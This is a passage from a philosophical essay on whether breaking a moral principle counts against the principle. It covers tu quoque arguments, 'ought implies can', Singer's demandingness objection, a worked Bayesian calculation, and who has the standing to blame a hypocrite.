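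The same signs help classify the Virginians. Patrick Henry's confession looks like weakness of will, though Hare would have to say that Henry was unable to free anyone or did not mean what he wrote. Jefferson is harder to classify. His remark about how profitable enslaved mothers were resembles Juliet's surprise at a good essay, because it shows how he thought about the people he owned when he was not arguing about their rights. Myrdal would say that Jefferson believed in equal liberty, and Mills that he believed in it only for white men, but on Schwitzgebel's view neither answer describes him accurately.

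## Philosophical arguments on whether breaking a principle counts against it

Suppose Ruth sincerely believes that no one should exploit a worker, but she is weak-willed. She scolds her neighbour for paying his cleaner $10 an hour. He finds out that she pays the same and says, "So much for your principle." He has shown that she is inconsistent, but it isn't obvious that he has given anyone a reason to doubt the principle.

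### The textbook verdict

Logic textbooks treat the *tu quoque* ("you too") reply as a fallacy. As Aikin sets out the argument they have in mind, a speaker recommends something for a reason but doesn't do it, so either the reason is false or the recommendation isn't worth following. The conclusion doesn't follow. If a father who smokes tells his son that smoking is unhealthy, the father's smoking doesn't make the claim false.

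*Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation, gives two reasons why it is a mistake to reject a claim because the speaker acts against it. The argument moves from facts about a speaker to the truth of what the speaker said, and from what someone does to what people ought to do. Its conclusion may still happen to be right. Suppose a man says that lying is always wrong, and a listener replies that he must be mistaken because he once lied to a killer who was looking for a victim. Many people would agree that the man is mistaken, but their reason would be that the lie saved a life, which would be just as good a reason if somebody else had told it.

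Some retorts that point to the accuser's own conduct are sound. If a seller who never delivered the goods demands payment because people ought to keep their contracts, the buyer can answer that the seller broke the contract first. The buyer accepts the rule and argues that it doesn't yet require him to pay.

Conduct is also stronger evidence against factual claims than against moral ones, as the economist Bryan Caplan argues in his blog post *You Don't Believe You!*. A meat-eater who says that everyone is obliged to be vegan may simply have a moral fault. If she says that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier, she is passing up something she calls better in every way, and the most likely explanation is that she doesn't believe it. Similarly, if Ruth claimed that paying a cleaner properly saves money because he works faster, her $10 would be good evidence that she doesn't believe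 that claim, but still poor evidence against her moral principle.

### What the charge can show about the speaker

Aikin thinks that people who accuse someone of hypocrisy often have a better argument than the one textbooks attribute to them. When a smoker tells his son not to smoke and the son replies "You don't have the right to lecture me", the son is challenging his father's authority to give the advice, not denying that smoking is unhealthy.

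One ground for this challenge is insincerity. If actions are a better guide than words to what people think, someone who constantly ignores her own advice may not believe it, and there is little point in deferring to an opinion she doesn't hold. This inference holds only if she breaks the rule regularly, in similar circumstances, and at about the time she recommends it. An atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind, which is no sign of insincerity. Ruth pays $10 every Friday, so her neighbour may fairly question her sincerity, even if she turns out to be sincere but weak-willed.

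The other ground is incompetence. Few people would take marriage advice from a man who beats his wife. His failing need not be the one he warns against, but it has to be in the same area. Aikin thinks critics took this too far with William Bennett, a former American official who preached the virtues and turned out to be a gambler. Heavy gambling may be a vice, but it is weak evidence about whether Bennett was right to praise honesty and loyalty.

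Losing authority matters only if people were relying on it. Ruth's neighbour doesn't have to take her word that exploitation is wrong, since he can consider the reasons himself. Aikin replies that a speaker's conduct can also cast doubt on her arguments, because a bad argument can look good to someone who doesn't know the subject. An advocate who ignores the policy she recommends may have left out some of the evidence. This is a sensible worry about a financial adviser who avoids the fund she sells, but a weak one about fair pay, since the neighbour knows as much about that as Ruth does.

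Fritts (2021), in *What Hypocrisy Tells Us*, adds that exposing an advocate as a hypocrite does not weaken any other evidence for her view. Her example is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, an American congresswoman who wore a dress with the words "Tax the Rich" to a gala where tickets cost at least $30,000. Someone who already favoured higher taxes for economic reasons had no reason to change their mind.

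### The impracticability argument

A charge of hypocrisy can also be aimed at the principle itself. Peter Schweizer, a conservative American writer, asked in 2005 how liberal prescriptions could work for everyone else if they did not work for the liberals who made them. Aikin reconstructs the reasoning behind this question. With Ruth as the speaker, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ruth says that everyone who employs a cleaner ought to pay at least the legal minimum.
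2. She therefore holds that she ought to pay it.
3. If she holds this, she will regularly pay it unless something prevents her.
4. Only three things could prevent her: she lacks the money, her circumstances are different, or the rule is impracticable.
5. She has the money, and her circumstances are not different.
6. She regularly pays less.
7. So the rule is impracticable.
8. If a rule is impracticable, nobody ought to follow it.
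9. So nobody ought to follow Ruth's rule.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Steps 1, 5 and 6 are true of Ruth, and step 2 follows from step 1 because her rule covers every employer.

Steps 3 and 4 are the weakest. Together they assume that a sincere person who can follow a rule will follow it, which is close to Hare's view. The list in step 4 leaves out most of the causes that psychologists have studied. Ruth may want the $5 for something else, avoid thinking about the matter, or judge her own conduct more gently than her neighbour's. If any of these could explain what she does, step 7 doesn't follow.

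The assumption is more reasonable for some people than for others. Caplan points out that when someone with a long record of keeping difficult principles breaks one, this is a sign she may not believe it. It could equally be a sign that the principle is harder to keep than it looks. We would therefore learn more from a lapse by a lifelong campaigner for cleaners' rights than from one by Ruth.

Step 7 is also a generalization from one person to everyone. One person who keeps a principle is enough to show that people can keep it. Edward Coles showed that a Virginian could free the people he owned, though he had to leave the state to do it.

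Step 8 relies on the maxim that "ought implies can", which means that a person ought to do something only if she is able to. The reasoning is that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. Most philosophers accept some version of the maxim, but there are counterexamples. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend for dinner at six, but deliberately goes to a cinema more than an hour away and is still there at half past five. He can no longer keep his promise, yet it would be odd to say that he is no longer obliged to. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used a case like this in 1984 and concluded that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, because there is usually no point in telling people to do what they can't.

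"Practicable" in steps 7 and 8 can also mean either what one person can do alone or what people can do together. Aikin imagines a robber holding up passengers on a train. If they all rush the robber, they will overpower him, but a passenger who rushes him alone will be shot. Someone who says "we should all rush him" and stays in his seat is not a hypocrite. Aikin compares this to the complaint that Al Gore flies around the world warning about carbon emissions. Gore could stop flying, but he would make a large sacrifice for almost no benefit unless governments and industries changed too. Ruth can't defend herself this way, because her cleaner would be better off with $15 whatever other employers did.

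### When a lapse supports the speaker's point

Aikin calls one of his replies "tu quoque judo" because it turns the force of the accusation against the accuser. The smoking father told his son that smoking is addictive. He still smokes though he believes he ought to stop, which is evidence that his warning is right. Aikin argues similarly that if Gore, a rich, well-informed man who knows that critics are watching, still can't avoid a large carbon footprint, ordinary people will find it even harder without new policies.

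The reply works only if the speaker's claim would explain the lapse. Scientific American's *The Truth about Hypocrisy* contrasts these cases with that of Eliot Spitzer, who prosecuted prostitution rings as New York's attorney general and later turned out to be a client of one. His visits did not support his case against prostitution. Ruth could use the reply if she argued that well-meaning householders will underpay cleaners as long as nobody checks, since her own conduct would be an example. Her argument would support inspections, but it would not excuse underpaying her cleaner.

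The Gore case is weaker than the smoker's because nicotine makes it hard to stop smoking, while nothing comparable makes it hard to stop flying. An advocate who finds a sacrifice unpleasant also has an obvious motive for calling it impossible.

### From "people do not" to "people cannot"

The impracticability argument is stronger if nearly everyone breaks the principle. Critics of socialism have long argued that people are too selfish by nature to live as it requires, and socialists have usually replied that people are not that selfish. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, grants the critics their view of human nature but questions whether it counts against socialism.

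Estlund, a political philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that "ought" implies "can". He then distinguishes three cases that people tend to confuse, in which a person could do something but doesn't, can't bring herself to do it, or can't do it at all. He defines being able to do something as tending to succeed if one tries and doesn't give up. He argues that only inability cancels a requirement, and that someone who can't bring herself to act may still be able to.

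Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside. Bill has no phobia or compulsion. He is so selfish that he can't bring himself to take the rubbish to the kerb, though he rather wishes he had more willpower. It would be silly for Bill to offer this as a reason why he need not stop. The same is true of Nina and Kim, who are just like him, and it would still be true if the whole human race were like him, because "typicality adds nothing".

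If selfishness cancelled moral requirements because it was natural, natural cruelty would cancel them too. But nobody would conclude that cruelty was permissible if people were cruel by nature.

Estlund leaves open whether "clinical" conditions such as addictions and phobias cancel a requirement, so the smoking father may have an excuse that Bill lacks. Other philosophers doubt that Estlund can draw the line there. Wiens (2015) argues that a lack of motivation can take away an ability, and with it a requirement, in at least one common kind of circumstance. Estlund defended his distinction in *Reply to Wiens* (2015) and repeated it in a 2020 paper, again arguing that Bill is able to take out his rubbish. Southwood thinks Estlund's objection fails, but sees in its failure a different way to resist appeals to human nature.

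The phrase "and not give up" raises one difficulty. By this definition, a prisoner who reveals a secret under torture was able to keep it, since he would have succeeded if he had not given in. Hardly anyone would say that he did wrong. Estlund can agree, but he has to say that the requirement to keep silent was too demanding, not that the prisoner was unable to meet it. He therefore needs to explain when a requirement is too demanding.

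What people will actually do still matters to anyone making plans. Estlund borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to accept a request to review a book and then write the review, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to refuse, and many philosophers agree. Even if they are right, he still ought to accept *and* write. Similarly, a city might sensibly drop a strict rule on cleaners' pay if it expected householders to respond by hiring people off the books, but the householders would still be obliged to pay properly.

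### How much morality may ask

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so, a principle hardly anyone lives by. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) sets out the comparison Singer's argument relies on. Most people think it unacceptable to let a child drown in a pond to save a new suit, yet many of them think it acceptable to spend money on luxuries when the same money could feed a starving child abroad. In both cases, a small sacrifice would help someone in need.

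The strong version of Singer's principle requires people to keep giving until another gift would hurt them about as much as it would help someone else. The demandingness objection is that morality cannot require so much, so the principle must be false. Singer also offered a weaker version, which requires people to give up only things of no moral importance, such as clothes they buy just to be fashionable, but would still change most well-off people's lives.

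Whether the objection succeeds depends on why we should think that morality doesn't require so much. If the reason is only that decent people don't give that much, the objection is a *tu quoque* against the whole population, and it fails for the same reason as the neighbour's. Singer's critics also can't easily say that people are unable to give more, since some people give away a tenth of their income or more. The ethics professors who praised giving that much but gave 3.7 per cent could presumably have done so too.

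Estlund describes a better reason to reject a principle than people's failure to live by it. The political theorist Joseph Carens imagined a society that uses taxes to share out all income equally, while citizens still feel obliged to earn as much as they can. Donald Moon objected that, under this principle, a composer whose music nobody buys would be failing in his duty, and Carens conceded that the principle was too demanding. Moon's objection rests on the value of writing music, so it would hold even if every composer could easily bring himself to become a banker.

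In 1982 Samuel Scheffler proposed a general rule that each person may give her own interests somewhat more weight than other people's, and so may keep things for herself even when giving them away would do more good overall. Shelly Kagan objected that the same extra weight would allow a person to harm others for her own benefit, as long as the harm was not too much greater than her gain. Scheffler's rule therefore needs a separate argument that doing harm is worse than failing to help.

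The philosopher David Sobel raised a broader objection in 2007. A principle that lets Ruth keep her money spares her a loss, but it may leave a starving child to die. Calling Singer's principle the demanding one already assumes that a loss morality requires of Ruth matters more than a loss it allows the child to suffer. The demandingness objection therefore relies on the distinction it was supposed to support.

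People also say that they need not help because many others could. Singer responded by adding idle bystanders to his example of a child drowning in a pond. Their presence does not seem to release anyone from saving the child.

Most people's failure to live by Singer's principle is weak evidence against it. It shows that people find the sacrifice unwelcome, which was already clear, but whether the sacrifice is too much to ask is a separate moral question. That question hardly arises for Ruth's principle, which would cost her $20 a week to keep if her cleaner works four hours each Friday.

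### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a breach should count against a principle. In an invented example, someone is 70 per cent sure that a principle is sound, meaning there are good reasons for everyone to follow it. She then learns that a person who professes it has broken it.

If breaking the principle pays, most people would probably break it whether or not it was sound. Let the chance of a breach be 0.8 if the principle is sound and 0.9 if it is not. The probability that it is sound after one breach is then (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 0.56 / 0.83, which is about 0.67. If keeping the principle costs nothing, a breach is more surprising:

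| Situation | Chance of a breach if the principle is sound | Chance if it is not | Probability that it is sound after one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking it pays | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Keeping it is free | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

Ruth's $10 belongs in the top row. An example for the bottom row is the principle that nobody should ever lie. People who hold it still falsely tell a dying man that his estranged son sent his love. They gain nothing by the lie and would defend it afterwards, so their conduct is a reason to think the principle needs an exception.

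Keeping a demanding principle is stronger evidence about whether it is sound than breaking it. In the top row, the chance that someone keeps the principle is 0.2 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is not, so one person who keeps it raises the probability that it is sound from 0.7 to 0.82. About six breaches would cancel that increase. Widespread failure therefore need not count against a principle. If 80 people in 100 broke this one, the result would favour its soundness, because about 90 would be expected to break it if it were unsound. Nobody knows real rates this precisely, and people copy each other, so their choices are not independent evidence.

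The calculation assumes that people are at least slightly more likely to follow a principle when there are good reasons for it. Someone who thinks conduct depends only on upbringing and self-interest should treat the two chances as equal, and then no breach would change her opinion of the principle.

Some philosophers deny that moral principles are true or false, but they can still call a principle sound if they would accept it after learning the facts and imagining themselves in everyone's position. Other people's conduct is then evidence about what a person would accept on reflection, as long as she resembles them in the relevant ways. A philosopher who thinks that every moral claim is false gives every principle zero probability of being sound, so no evidence from conduct will change her view.

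### Endorsement that costs nothing

Finding that people break a principle can also remove a reason to believe it without giving a reason against it. Suppose endorsing a principle requires sacrifice, and a person would endorse it with a chance of 0.5 if it were sound and 0.2 if it were not. One endorsement would then raise the probability that the principle is sound from 0.7 to 0.85. If endorsing it requires little sacrifice, as it may when people don't follow it, almost everyone will endorse it whether or not it is sound. With chances of 0.95 and 0.9, one endorsement raises the probability only to 0.71.

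Suppose someone's confidence in a principle rose from 0.7 to 0.85 because people endorsed it. If she then learns that endorsing it required little of them, her confidence should fall to about 0.71. She has no reason to go below 0.7, because easy praise for a principle is not evidence against it.

This is roughly the position of anyone who believes in human rights because nearly everyone agrees with them. Governments voted for the Universal Declaration when it was not binding, and survey respondents can agree with general rights without having to give anything up. If Mills is right, some who endorsed rights for "all men" did not mean everyone. Wide endorsement therefore supports human rights less than it appears to. This does not weaken the reasons of someone who believes in them because of what torture does to people.

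People's endorsement of a principle is more credible when they break it themselves, because the endorsement reflects badly on them. Courts give weight to admissions for a similar reason. Patrick Henry owned slaves and so had a strong motive to find slavery defensible, yet he wrote that he could not justify it. An ethicist who eats meat and calls it wrong would be more comfortable believing it was permissible. However, people may also profess high standards because they enjoy being admired for them.

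### Which side should give way

Ruth can make herself consistent by paying $15, by giving up her principle, or by finding a relevant difference that she would still accept if the roles were reversed. Consistency requires her to do one of these but does not favour any of them. Among Americans who noticed the conflict between equality and slavery, some rejected slavery, as Douglass did, and others rejected equality, as Calhoun did.

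The best-known method for deciding what to change is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of logical inference in 1955, and John Rawls applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her judgments about cases and looks for principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until they fit. In the wider version, she also considers rival theories and relevant facts.

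Rawls excluded from reflective equilibrium the judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He would exclude Ruth's feeling on Friday that $10 is fair, since she keeps the difference. Laboratory studies of self-serving judgment suggest that this precaution is wise. An act is not itself a judgment, so it can enter the process only through the judgment it expresses, if any.

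Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a method that starts from pairs of cases instead of principles. In their main example, as Paulo retells it, Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter in the Second World War, collapsed at the door of a family in the mountains. The mother pitied him but thought it madness not to hand him over, because the Nazis would kill her family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if Marius himself were in Jan's position. The family was appalled at the thought of anyone surrendering Marius, saw no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and decided to save Jan.

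Campbell and Kumar call two responses practically inconsistent if they concern similar cases and would lead to incompatible acts if the cases were the same. Ruth's condemnation of her neighbour and her leniency towards herself fit this description. Paulo uses Singer's pond to show how people resolve such a conflict:

1. They react quickly to both cases: save the drowning child, but feel free to keep the money.
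2. They notice that the cases are alike and look for a difference, such as distance.
3. If distance doesn't seem to matter morally, they feel uncomfortable about the inconsistency.
4. They either revise the reaction that now seems less defensible or propose another difference, such as the presence of other people who could help.
5. If they propose a new difference, they test it on a new case, such as a pond with bystanders, and start again.

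The method doesn't guarantee an answer. Marius's mother could have stayed consistent by replying that a family in Oslo ought to give him up too. People also have to judge which reaction is less defensible, and such judgments can be unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Reasoning* notes that the order in which people read imaginary cases affects their verdicts, even among professional philosophers. Kumar and May are more hopeful in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, arguing that consistency reasoning can improve attitudes and behaviour on charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat, especially among people who trust one another.

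### When conduct carries a judgment

People sometimes act more wisely by breaking their principles than by following them. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner. When he has a chance to turn Jim in, he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the case in 1974 to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality. Huck and Ruth are both weak-willed by Davidson's definition.

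Huck and Ruth differ in what they gain. Huck gains nothing by protecting Jim and risks trouble, so temptation doesn't explain his conduct, and his reluctance to turn Jim in probably reflects something he has noticed about him. Ruth saves $5 an hour by paying her cleaner $10. Her conduct would be worth weighing against her principle if she also paid $10 when spending someone else's money, defended the wage calmly to her cleaner, and would have accepted it in his place.

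Parents who spend an evening reading to their children, when they could be earning money for famine relief, fall between Huck and Ruth. They enjoy it, so they are not disinterested. But they don't regard it as a lapse, they would want other parents to do the same, and adults are glad that someone read to them as children. This gives some support to the view that the strongest version of Singer's principle is too demanding, though it doesn't support having a second holiday home. However, it leaves out the views of the people who might have received the money, and a parent who imagines changing places with others has to include them.

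### Who may blame others

When the neighbour says "So much for your principle", he may mean only that Ruth is in no position to criticise him. Philosophers would say that she lacks the standing to blame him. Someone can lack standing even if what she says is true. Even if the neighbour is right that he owes Ruth no apology, he still owes his cleaner $5 an hour.

R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that anyone who blames another person commits herself to examining her own conduct. A hypocrite exposes others to blame while protecting herself from it, and so treats their interests as less important than hers. Fritz and Miller go further and argue that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame others. In their view, people have that right because they are moral equals, and someone who is ready to blame others for a fault but not herself rejects that equality.

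Macalester Bell, a philosopher who doubts that hypocrites lose their standing to blame, asked why hypocrisy should differ from other faults in blaming. Blame can also be arrogant or petty, and we criticise arrogant people for how they blame without saying they have lost the right to do it. Fritz and Miller answer that arrogance and pettiness need not involve denying that people are morally equal, and they say no rival account meets Bell's challenge. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that people who blame themselves more harshly than others also treat people unequally, yet nobody thinks they lose the right to blame. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) distinguishes three main challenges to the account and argues that it survives them all.

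Bell's doubt matters in practice. If only people without a fault could object to it, few could object to common wrongs, and the victims would be worse off. Ruth's silence about her neighbour does nothing for her own cleaner. *Tu Quoque?* suggests the more modest rule that the "moral ledger" between two people ought to be roughly even before one chastises the other. A man who has often missed appointments may still say that people should keep them, but he is badly placed to scold a friend who forgets one. On this view, Ruth may say that her neighbour's cleaner deserves $15, and she should say the same of her own.

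### Hypocrites as false signallers

If hypocrisy is such poor evidence against a principle, there must be another reason the accusation works so well. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people who condemn an act suggest that they don't do it themselves. On this account, hypocrites gain a good reputation by deception, and this is what people resent.

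Their four studies tested the steps of this explanation. Condemning a wrong made a person look morally good, more convincingly than saying directly that she behaved well. People also judged hypocrites more harshly than liars. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music and condemned the practice than of one who downloaded it and falsely denied doing so.

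Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. If people objected mainly to the inconsistency between words and conduct, they should have judged honest hypocrites more harshly. The studies all came from one team. They asked about characters in short descriptions, so they don't show how people treat a real person who has just criticised them.

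The philosophers Schaefer and Jeffers have since built the idea of false signals into a model from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) reports their view that understanding the purpose of the reaction to hypocrisy can help people tell a proper accusation from one that merely seeks attention or political advantage. If the reaction serves to keep moral talk honest, an accuser can fairly object that someone misled others about her own conduct, but this doesn't count against the principle she praised.

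Ruth could end the deception without first finding the money to pay her cleaner more. She could tell her neighbour that they both underpay their cleaners and that both ought to stop. He could no longer say that she was pretending, and he would have to answer the point about his own cleaner's wages.
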